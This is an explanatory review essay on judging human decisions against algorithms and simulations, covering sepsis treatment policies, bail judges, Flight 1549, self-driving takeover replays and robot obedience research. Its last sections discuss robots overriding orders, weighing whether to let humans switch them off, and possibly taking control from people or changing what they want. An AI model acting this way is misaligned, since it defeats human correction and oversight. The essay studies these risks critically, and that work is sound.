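Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor who was not involved in OVISS, told CHEST Physician in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. She thinks it does show that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier, as guidelines already recommend. She adds that local habits affect the timing, and that some hospitals require a central line, a tube into a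 large vein, before giving the drug. Such hospitals may differ in other ways that affect survival, so her conclusion about earlier vasopressin also needs a trial to confirm it.

As a first step, a trial under way at the Cleveland Clinic (NCT06709573) uses software in the hospital's record system to randomly assign patients with septic shock to early or standard vasopressin, with the timing based on their norepinephrine dose. As of June 2026, FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* listed a planned enrolment of 300 patients in one intensive-care unit. The main aim is to find out whether the software can produce two groups that actually start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. The trial does not test the OVISS rule, and it is too small to settle whether earlier vasopressin affects mortality. A trial would need nearly 1,500 patients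 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%.

### When recorded severity misleads as well

In OVISS, the worry is information missing from the record. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026), a study of stroke patients, found that a policy can also appear to beat doctors because of how severe patients' illness was, even when that severity is recorded. Rhee used a Korean registry of 129,033 patients and trained policies on the 44,894 admitted from 2018 onwards. The policies chose among six combinations of drugs, mostly to prevent blood clots. The reward depended mainly on each patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

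Importance sampling was unusable here because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients. Rhee instead used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which fits a separate model of the action values that would result from following a given policy. Estimates from the action values learned in the policy's own training were 5 to 131 times as large, a severe case of the overestimation that comes from using one model both to choose actions and to evaluate them.

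With a standard reward, the policy beat the doctors by 0.0069. With an added penalty for getting worse in the first three days, it beat them by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value above 18. The second result was secure by the usual tests, but the gain amounts to only about 6% of one point on the disability scale.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition at admission, before any treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. A patient who was likely to be severely disabled but recovered somewhat now gave a higher reward than one who was expected to do well and did. The model accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. After the same correction to the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the outcome was disability after one year, a gain of 0.0133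 became a loss of 0.0004.

Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*. The reward mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival, and the evaluation wrongly counts some of that as an effect of treatment. The E-value does not detect this because it concerns hidden factors that influence both treatment and outcome, but here severity is known and enters through the reward.

In an exact calculation, the subtraction would not have changed the policy's gain over the doctors. A patient's outlook on arrival is the same whichever treatment follows, so removing it lowers the value of the policy and that of the doctors equally. The gain disappeared, which suggests that the fitted model had failed to adjust properly for severity, even though it had the data to do so. Some of the change may also be noise, because the confidence intervals before and after the correction overlap slightly.

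Rhee notes that the correction may remove up to about 27% of a real treatment effect, which is not enough to account for the fall. The setting also left little room for improvement, since doctors in these hospitals mostly followed the guidelines. And 98% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions, so there was hardly a sequence of states to learn from. Sepsis records change far more from hour to hour. But Rhee notes that the AI Clinician paper, like two other widely cited studies, reports neither fitted Q-evaluation nor any check for severity in the reward.

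### Mistakes that no private information can excuse

Rambachan proves that, under certain conditions, records can show that doctors made mistakes even though the doctors may have seen something the records lack. The method tests whether any goal in a stated class, combined with any private information, could make a person's choices reasonable. If no such combination could, the person is making systematic prediction mistakes. The test does not use a learned policy as the standard.

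His main example is bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that these decisions are supposed to depend on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. The judge may learn something useful from the defendant's manner or from a relative in the courtroom. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, points out that judges also respond to irrelevant cues, so unrecorded information can make their predictions worse.

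Rambachan assumes that a judge wants to avoid both detaining people who would have appeared in court and releasing people who would not. The judge can give these two errors any relative weight, and the weights can differ between, say, younger and older defendants. Among defendants to whom the same weights apply, a consistent judge must release only those whose risk of not appearing, given everything the judge knows, is at or below some threshold, and detain only those whose risk is at or above it.

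This gives a test that uses only averages. Sort the defendants into types by features such as their criminal record. If the judge's predictions are accurate, then

highest failure rate among any type released ≤ threshold ≤ lowest failure rate among any type detained.

If one type of released defendant fails to appear more often than some type of detained defendant would have, the judge has ranked the two types wrongly. The judge's private information cannot justify the ranking, because any good reason to trust the first type or detain the second would already be reflected in these failure rates.

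### What the test requires

The test needs two further assumptions, and Rambachan proves that without either one it can never find a mistake.

The first assumption is that some of the recorded features affect only the judge's predictions and not the judge's goal. If every feature could change the goal, a separate threshold for each type of defendant would explain any pattern of decisions. Sandholtz and colleagues faced the same difficulty in football, where a suitable attitude to risk could explain almost any punt. With judges, one might allow the defendant's race and age to affect how harsh a judge wants to be, but assume that earlier failures to appear matter only as evidence of what the defendant will do.

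The second is a limit on the unobserved outcomes. Detained defendants cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows how often they would have if released. If that rate could be anything up to 100%, the judge could always have been right to detain them. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each court and shift, so different judges see similar defendants. The more lenient judges' decisions therefore reveal what would have happened to some of those whom a stricter judge detained.

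Suppose lenient judges release 95% of a certain low-risk type of defendant, and 9% of all defendants of this type are released and fail to appear. The failure rate for the whole type is then at most 14%, even if all of the 5% detained would have failed to appear. A stricter judge releases 70% of the same type, and 6% of the type are released and fail to appear. At most another 8% would have failed to appear among the 30% detained, which is 8/30 of them, or about 27%.

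Now suppose the same judge releases some defendants of a high-risk type, of the same race and age, and 40% of them fail to appear. This is above 27%, so the judge could have reduced both kinds of error by detaining more of the high-risk type and releasing more of the first type. That is true whatever the judge saw in the courtroom and however the judge weighs the two errors.

### The result for New York judges

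Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 cases in all. There were too many combinations of features to compare one by one, so he trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. The model is used only to form these groups. Whether the test finds that a judge made mistakes depends on how often the released defendants in each group actually failed to appear, and on the limits on that rate for detained defendants. A poor model would therefore make mistakes harder to find, but would not lead the test to find mistakes that weren't there.

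After a correction for testing many judges at once, at least 20% of the judges failed the test when their goals could depend on both race and age. At least 32% failed when their goals could depend on race and the seriousness of the charge. A judge who passes may still make mistakes that cannot be detected from the data.

The judges who failed the test did not respond strongly enough to differences in risk. They treated the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants as more alike than they were, and most of their detectable mistakes involved those defendants. A judge could also fail without mispredicting anything, if a feature that Rambachan assumed was irrelevant to the goal actually affected it. For example, a judge might consider it worse to jail someone who cares for a child, and defendants with children might have different criminal records from those without. He therefore reports the results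 under several assumptions about which features can affect the goal.

He also estimated the effect of letting an algorithm decide in place of the judges who failed. Replacing only their decisions at the extremes of predicted risk did at least as well as the existing system, and improved his worst-case measure of social welfare by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions could reduce that measure by up to 25%, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates. So even when a judge is demonstrably wrong about some defendants, it can be better to let that judge decide the other cases.

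The test would be harder to apply to septic shock. A bail decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome, while vasopressin is meant to change the outcome, so no patient's outcome can be observed both with and without it. Rambachan extends the theory to treatments of this kind, but the test would still need something like the random assignment of judges. Differences between hospitals are a poor substitute. In the OVISS data, doctors in Boston gave vasopressin to 47% of patients and those in a Pennsylvania hospital group gave it to 24%, but the patients differed too. According to the records, 57% of the Pennsylvania patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 1% in Boston. It would be better to use a hospital where the duty rota determines which doctor a patient gets.

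## Human takeovers and an emergency landing replayed in simulation

Hospital records show only what happened after the treatment a patient received, but after an emergency in the air or on the road, investigators can sometimes recreate the situation in a simulator and try a different choice. Even if the simulated aircraft then reaches a runway, or the simulated car avoids a crash, that does not necessarily mean the person made a mistake.

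In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. For its 2010 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used simulators to find out whether the plane could have reached an airport instead.

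### Fifteen attempts to reach a runway

The investigators set up an Airbus engineering simulator with the weather, weight and flight path of the accident. They used human pilots, rather than an AI agent, as the standard of comparison. They briefed these pilots fully beforehand, and the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed.

The investigators discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator malfunctions. In the other 15, the pilots landed successfully eight times. They succeeded in five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) quotes a filing in which Airbus, the aircraft's maker, concluded that a return to runway 13 was technically feasible, but that the river landing still seemed the most appropriate decision.

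Sullenberger did not know in advance that the engines would fail or which runway would be best. He took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the engine-failure checklist five seconds later. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, because he did not know how badly they were damaged. To allow time for understanding the problem and choosing a response, the investigators had a pilot in the simulator wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and the attempt failed.

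They made only one such run, which is very little evidence. If the delay had made no difference and the chance of success had stayed at eight in 15, a single attempt would still have had a 47% chance of failing. The flight data are stronger evidence that the delay mattered. The aircraft peaked at about 3,060 feet and had descended to about 1,650 feet 40 seconds later. It gained some speed in exchange, but a gliding aircraft cannot regain that height.

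The NTSB concluded that landing on the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". The simulator may have reproduced the glide well, but the comparison was unfair because it assumed that Sullenberger would have followed up as the simulator pilots did, and they had time and knowledge that he lacked. Judging a chess move with a tablebase similarly assumes follow-up moves that the player may not find.

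The runs were also scored only on whether the aircraft landed. A direct return to LaGuardia would have crossed Manhattan, and Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice". A failed attempt could have killed people on the ground as well as everyone on board. Even with the briefed pilots' 53% success rate, a pilot might reasonably have preferred the river.

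### Judging the water landing itself

The investigators also tested the landing on water in the simulator. The aircraft's certification assumed that it would meet the surface at an angle of about half a degree, but on the real flight the angle was 3.4 degrees. When pilots aimed for half a degree in the simulator, they came in at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 usable runs. An Airbus test pilot flew the other run using a special technique. The captain's steeper angle therefore reflects a standard that most pilots could not meet, rather than poor flying.

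The report does identify a shortcoming in Sullenberger's flying. He thought he had kept a safe margin above the lowest recommended speed, but the flight recorder shows he was 15 to 19 knots below it during the last 200 feet. This contributed to a hard impact and damage to the fuselage. The NTSB attributes the low speed partly to workload and stress, and notes that other alarms had suppressed the low-speed warning. Investigators could establish this error without simulating an alternative, because the captain had said what speed he intended to fly and the recorder showed a different one.

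### Replaying a safety driver's takeover

Developers of self-driving cars routinely use similar replays. During testing, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes control if something seems wrong. The takeover may prevent a crash, but nobody sees what the car would have done otherwise. Fortune (2016) described how Google replayed these moments in a simulator and determined that 13 of 69 takeovers for safety reasons had prevented the car from hitting something.

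Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. A detailed early account of its method is in Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them. The replay went as follows:

1. Start the simulated car with the position, direction, speed and acceleration that the real car had just before the takeover.
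2. Give the driving software the recorded sensor data and simulate how the car would have moved.
3. Keep all other road users on the paths they actually took, and check whether any of them overlaps with the simulated car.
4. If one does, replace that road user's recorded path with a prediction of how a person would have braked or swerved, and check again.
5. If there is still contact, estimate how severe it would have been.

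The paper counts 47 contacts, of which 20 really happened and 27 occurred only in simulation. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so the 27 simulated contacts imply more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 230 miles or so. This percentage is very weak evidence of how often operators were wrong to fear a crash, because it covers every time an operator switched off automated driving, and only a tiny fraction of those had to do with safety.

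### What other people would have done

Replaying a takeover requires predicting how other people would have reacted to something that never happened. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car, and the car behind runs into it because the recorded driver had no reason to brake. A real driver would probably have braked, which is why the fourth step is necessary.

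Whether a takeover counts as having prevented a crash can depend on one assumption about the other driver. Late one night, a Waymo car met another vehicle coming the wrong way in its lane. In the replay, the Waymo car brakes to a complete stop and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have kept going. If Waymo had assumed the driver was alert enough to swerve, the takeover would have looked unnecessary.

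The method uses its model of human reactions only when the first check finds an overlap, so the model can rule out false collisions but cannot detect collisions that the check misses. Suppose an operator swerves, and a pedestrian who was about to step into the road notices and stays on the kerb. In the replay, the car drives straight on, but the pedestrian stays on the kerb, as in the recording. The check finds no overlap, so the method does not use the model, although the pedestrian might have walked in front of the car without the swerve.

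The model also gives only one response to each situation, while real drivers vary. Suppose the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to react in each of 1,000 replays. If the model always reacts in one second but one real driver in ten needs more than 1.5, the replays would show no collisions, when real drivers would have had about 100. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some replays without a collision might have ended in one, for instance if another driver was distracted. They suggest giving each outcome a probability instead.

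These problems are smaller than they would be in a long simulation. The replay starts from a real situation and has to predict only a few seconds, during which people can do little except brake, swerve or carry on. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that Waymo also compares the simulated car with the real one on closed tracks, for example by checking that hard braking in the simulator matches the car's actual performance. This comparison helps with predicting the car's own motion, but not the reactions of other drivers.

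### Sensor data from a path the car never took

Recorded sensor data show the road from where the car actually was. If an operator travelling at 45 mph brakes fairly hard (slowing by 5 metres per second every second) and the software would not have braked, the real and simulated cars are 10 metres apart after two seconds and about 40 metres after four. A child behind a parked van might be visible from one position and hidden from the other.

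Developers can rebuild the scene in three dimensions from the recording, but the images degrade when the simulated route differs too much from the original. Waymo (2026) describes a newer approach, the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) for routes the car never drove. Its stated uses include testing whether the car could have safely driven more confidently where it gave way.

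Generated images look complete even where the recording has gaps. If the recording doesn't show what was behind the van, the model has to fill the space with something plausible, usually an empty pavement. A replay could then show a safe outcome because it left out the child that the operator had seen. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for testing driving software in simulators of this kind, warns against the opposite mistake of automatically treating a dangerous-looking generated event as evidence of a software failure. It separates real failures from artefacts of the simulator. The same caution should apply to events that look safe.

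### Which version of the software

Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software that was running in the car at the time. Newer software might have handled more of the situations, but they thought that testing it on the 2019 takeovers could be misleading, because Waymo had used those takeovers to improve it. Good results would partly reflect fixes to problems the developers already knew about.

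The choice of software also matters for judging the operator. If the car would have crashed with the old software but not with the new, the takeover was necessary when it happened. Replaying with the new software is still useful for deciding whether the car needs the same help in future.

### Why a justified takeover can look unnecessary

An operator has to act before knowing whether there will be a crash. Aurora develops self-driving trucks, and according to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, operators may take over when they believe an unsafe situation might occur. Aurora may then replay the event in simulation to see how well the truck would have performed without the takeover.

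Suppose an operator takes over in 1,000 situations, each with a 5% chance of a crash if the software stays in control. A perfect replay without the takeovers would show no crash in about 950 of them. If the inconvenience of a takeover counts as 1 unit of harm and a crash counts as 200, taking over every time does 1,000 units of harm, while leaving the software in control does about 10,000. The operator was therefore right to take over every time, but labeling each takeover by what would have happened without it would mark about 95% of them as unnecessary.

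Judging whether an operator is too cautious requires the crash rate across many takeovers that looked alike at the time, as with the groups of defendants in the bail study. According to Google's figures, 13 of 69 takeovers, or 19%, prevented a contact. If the simulator was roughly right, operators who intervened at that level of risk were hardly overcautious, even though about four in five takeovers did not prevent a contact.

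Aurora has used replays in a published performance measure, the Autonomy Performance Indicator. Its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines the indicator as the share of miles that needed no help from an operator in the truck or other on-site support. Miles on which the truck did receive help also count toward that share if internal analysis "including simulation" finds that the truck had not required it. Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that 95% of loads hauled with the launch version of the software that quarter scored 100%, and that trucks began regular driverless runs on 27 April.

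Without such a rule, a nervous operator could make capable software look bad, and a company might be tempted to discourage operators from intervening. But every intervention wrongly judged "not required" improves the score, and neither letter states how many miles counted because of this rule. Aurora had to complete a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that the trucks were safe enough to run without a driver, rather than use the indicator as the test.

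### When people step in

These replays mostly check for collisions, but people also take over for other reasons. The *Q-OIL* study found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled. It recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and the researchers used held-out data to test several ways of predicting interventions.

| Prediction based on | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions predicted |
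|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Quality of the robot's current action | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress | 18% | 61% |

Recent progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted were false alarms, leaving much of people's behaviour unexplained. The setup may also have favoured this predictor, since participants were supposed to intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Safety drivers may behave differently, because they watch for danger and a simulated robot arm cannot injure anyone.

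Still, the finding exposes a weakness in judging a takeover from the moment it happens. Suppose a truck has waited two minutes behind a stopped van, and the operator finally steers round it. A replay of the next few seconds without the takeover shows the truck standing in its lane, with no collision and no obviously bad action. Labeling the takeover "unnecessary" would be correct if the only goal were to avoid a crash, but the operator was trying to get the truck moving. Judging that decision would require replaying a much longer period, in which predictions about other traffic are less reliable.

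In the study, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The robot ended up further from its goal in 30% of the periods when people had control. After a typical human correction, it needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in human demonstrations.

These scores come from a program trained on the same tasks, so they depend on the assumption that the program acts optimally. People sometimes used a different strategy from the program, such as grasping an object from the other side. A person who starts on a sound plan may look wasteful if the program then finishes the task with a different strategy. The controls were simplified, which may have made people clumsier than they would be with their own hands.

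Even if the scores are right, a person who corrects a robot poorly may still have been right to intervene. An operator may correctly see that a car is in trouble and then brake too late or steer badly. In two of the real collisions in Waymo's data, the operator had taken over and the car was hit anyway. In the replays, both collisions were moderately more severe when the software stayed in control. Someone who knew only that the cars were hit might have blamed the operators for interventions that helped.

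The hand-off models discussed earlier learn from disagreements between a driver and a program, and these labels would cause similar errors in them. A system trained to treat a takeover as human error whenever the simulation shows no crash would learn to resist the operator in the risky situations where caution is most valuable.

### What developers gain from replays

The developers' case for replay is strongest when the aim is to find faults in the car. If Waymo had counted only real collisions, it would have missed more than half of the 47 contacts, because its operators were skilled enough to prevent them. The company could not responsibly have told operators to let the crashes happen. Replays also give engineers a library of difficult situations for testing each new version of the software.

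A replay that shows a crash is a good reason to examine the software, because if the crash would not really have happened, engineers only lose some time investigating it. A replay that shows no crash is a weak reason to criticise the operator for taking over. If the takeover was in fact necessary, the developer may leave a fault in place or teach operators to wait longer next time.

Driving without an operator tests the predictions directly. With operators on board, Waymo's cars had about one real or simulated contact every 130,000 miles. At that rate, the 65,000 driverless miles in the 2020 paper should have produced about half a contact. There was one, when another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, but that is far too little driving to confirm the prediction. By February 2026 Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, which would be enough, but its software,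 vehicles and cities had changed since 2019. A fair test would compare replays of recent takeovers with driverless trips on the same roads, using the same version of the software.

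## A robot deciding whether an order is a mistake

An engineer who wrongly labels a takeover "unnecessary" can review the replay, but a robot that wrongly treats an order as a mistake may already have disobeyed it. Obeying every order isn't safe either. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

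### Learning what someone wants from their orders

In the model that Milli and colleagues analyse, a human and a robot share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. In each round the human orders one of the available actions, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as travel time and comfort, and the robot has to work out the weights. A choice in one round never affects later rounds.

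The orders are noisy in the same way as the pilots' choices in the landing game:

P(order a) ∝ exp(value(a) / β)

β sets how noisy the orders are. With two actions and a β of 2, the human orders the worse action 27% of the time if it is worse by 2 points, and less than 1% of the time if it is worse by 10.

The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores highest under them. It has no action values from a simulator, so it judges today's order against the same person's other orders.

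Milli and colleagues define a robot's *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward it gets compared with following every order literally. They prove that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage if its model of the human is correct. It should obey every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If someone orders the worse of two routes 30% of the time, the robot can still learn which one they prefer after enough trips, and then choose it every time. A less rational human leaves more room for improvement, but the robot takes longer to learn from their noisier orders.

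### Overriding a correct order

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose a car cannot detect ambulances, so the situations in which it has received 100 orders all look alike to it.

| | Ordered to drive on | Ordered to pull over |
|---|---|---|
| No ambulance | 97 | 1 |
| Ambulance behind | 0 | 2 |

The car can only treat the three orders to pull over as noise. Its best fit values driving on above pulling over by β × ln(97/3), or about 3.5β, so the car drives on every time. Suppose a needless stop loses 1 point and blocking an ambulance loses 20. Over the 100 orders, a car that obeys loses 1 point and a car that overrides the three orders loses 40, so the autonomy advantage is −0.39 points per order. With an ambulance detector, the car would override only the one mistaken order and gain 0.01 points per order compared with obeying.

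The car learned its values from the owner's own orders, and it still treats the owner's best decisions as errors.

Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten actions, ten features and a β of 2. A robot that was missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. For the car, extra features would be a lasting solution only if one of them was related to ambulances.

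### A wrong estimate of how often people err

The robot may also have the wrong value of β. This doesn't change how it ranks actions if it uses the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the weights that make the recorded orders most probable, because a wrong β multiplies all the weights by the same number. In the example, driving on comes out ahead by 3.5β whatever β is.

A robot that also uses prior beliefs is more sensitive to β, which represents how careless it assumes people are. Suppose a car starts out 80% sure that its passenger prefers the motorway by 1 point, and 20% sure that they prefer the coast road by 1 point. The passenger orders the coast road. If β is 0.5, someone who prefers the coast road is 7.4 times as likely to give this order as someone who prefers the motorway, so the car's estimate that the passenger prefers the coast road rises to 65%, and it obeys. If β is 1, they are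 only 2.7 times as likely to give it, so the estimate rises to just 40%, and the car treats the order as a mistake and takes the motorway.

The optimal robot in the proof is of this second kind. Milli and colleagues suggest that the simpler estimate may be better in practice because it tolerates a wrong β. It does not tolerate systematic errors, such as always underestimating how long the coast road takes.

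### A check for missing features

A robot that uses maximum likelihood should obey the first order it receives, as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. (This needs a generous upper limit on the weights.) If the robot would often disobey a first order, its list of features is probably incomplete. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Obey the first ten orders, whatever they are.
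2. For each of them, estimate the weights from that order alone and check whether the robot would have followed it.
3. If the robot would have followed nearly all of them, let it act on its own estimates from then on. Otherwise, keep obeying.

Suppose a car chooses among ten routes using only their travel times. An owner who likes short drives would order the fastest route, and one who likes long drives would order the slowest, so neither preference explains an order to take the fourth fastest. If the owner chooses by scenery, and scenery is unrelated to speed, about eight in ten orders will fit neither preference. In the simulations, testing for such orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

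The test would not have helped in the ambulance example. With only two options, some weight on travel time can explain either order, so the car passes. Even with more options, ambulances are so rare that the first ten orders would probably not involve one.

A careless person can also give inexplicable orders, and the test does not distinguish these from orders based on a missing feature. The robot obeys in both cases, which fits the researchers' advice to err on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

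### The reason to leave the off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can prevent a human from switching it off. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure how good the action is. Its incentive to wait is

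E[value if the human decides] − max(E[value of acting], 0),

where E stands for the expected value.

For example, the robot might estimate an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A perfectly rational human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, which is worth 8, so the robot should wait. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth

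0.8 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × 20 × q = 8 − 12q.

This is more than 4 only if q is below one third. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good needs a more reliable human, with q below about 10%. If the robot is certain, the human can only make things worse, so the robot has reason to wait only for someone who never errs. This may be right when the human is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give.

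The q that matters here is the robot's estimate. In the ambulance example, the missing feature makes the car too sure that driving on is right and leads it to count three mistakes by the owner when there was only one. Both errors weaken the car's incentive to let the owner stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may lack a crucial fact about the world and choose something the human knows to be disastrous.

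Designers could make the robot less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of the human's preferences, it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is more uncertain than that, it asks about actions it could safely have taken, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions to choose from.

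### Options the person did not have

A robot can also misjudge someone if it is wrong about which options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

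In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a walker can get home only by crossing eight or nine squares of lava, and chooses eight. If the robot's list of possible routes contains the eight-square route and others with one or three squares, the walker seems to have picked the most lava available, so the robot infers that the walker likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch between a robot's list of a person's options and the person's real options. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in small grid worlds with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points, and compared each robot with one that had the correct list. In the typical case the mismatch made no difference, but the average loss varied widely between kinds. When the list contained all the person's options plus a better one, the average loss was 0.23 points. When it contained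 a better option but lacked some of the real ones, the average loss was 2.06 points and the worst was 24.7.

The researchers suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. The peanut example shows that a list can also be too long, although this usually does less damage. A robot that judges orders would need to know which alternatives the person had noticed, and a list of orders does not show this.

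### One behaviour, many goals

All these methods assume something about how people turn goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why they have to. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward, or goal, and p is the *planner*, which turns a goal into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

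For any policy and any goal, some planner produces that policy when given that goal. The one-line proof defines a planner that produces the observed policy whatever goal it receives. More observation does not help identify the goal, since the result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

Suppose a driver pulls over whenever a large vehicle comes up behind, and otherwise drives on. A sensible explanation is that the driver wants to let ambulances past but cannot tell them from vans. Three other combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it predict exactly the same behaviour.

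| Goal | Planner | How often the driver errs |
|---|---|---|
| None, since every outcome is worth 0 | A fixed habit that ignores the goal | Never |
| 1 point for each action the driver in fact takes, 0 for any other | Choose the highest immediate reward | Never |
| −1 point for each action the driver in fact takes, 0 for any other | Choose the lowest immediate reward | Always |

The driver's error rate can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which pair one accepts.

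A preference for simple theories does not rule out these explanations, absurd as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the driver's policy, and the three pairs in the table need only a few instructions more. The sensible pair also has to specify what the driver wants and the exact size of every bias, so its program is probably longer. Simplicity also fails to distinguish the sensible pair from its mirror image, in which the driver wants to block ambulances and always chooses the worst action for that goal, because the mirror image adds only two minus signs.

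The argument that the sensible pair is longer is informal, and the proofs about the other pairs require a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol, but choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is sensible.

When a simulator's designers fix the reward R, any departure from the optimal policy has to come from the planner and so counts as an error. This relies on the shared-goal assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call a *normative assumption*, meaning one that observations of behaviour cannot supply. The football researchers who inferred coaches' risk preferences instead assumed that the coaches planned without errors. In the landing game, researchers fixed the goal and let beliefs about the dynamics vary.

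People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which researchers could try to identify. Researchers could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She might calculate from the cards that she will probably win, or she might judge from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose and call to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. An observer who could read that calculation would still have to know what each part of it stood for.

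They also conclude from the obedience result that if a robot serves an irrational person best by overriding their orders, it may serve them even better by taking control away from them. The robot might also change what the person wants to something easier to provide, then count the change as success.

### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues accept the theorem and ask how little they need to assume. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the person's goal in some of the tasks. A neural network learns how the person plans, and the program uses this to infer the person's goal from their behaviour.

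The experiments used simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum possible.

| How the program modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% |
| Assumed to make random errors | 80% |
| Learned, with the goal known in some tasks | 90% |
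| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned, starting from nothing | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without an assumption that the person was roughly competent, the program learned to predict behaviour, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless.

When the person was optimal, the neural network, which learned its planner, scored about 87%, compared with 98% for a program with an exact planner. But the exact planner scored only 9% when the person made random errors. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, and they did not test real people.

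Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples whose goals are known. The network came close to the highest possible score on the 2019 benchmark, and it also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. The method needs no theory of human error, but people must behave the same way in training and in use. Someone also has to supply the known goals, so the method still relies on the normative assumption.

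The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which requests demonstrations about unclear features, also allows for a person being more careful about some features than others. It uses a separate noise level for each feature, and different levels for ordinary and requested demonstrations. If someone neglects a feature at first but takes care over it when asked, the robot can infer that the feature matters to them.

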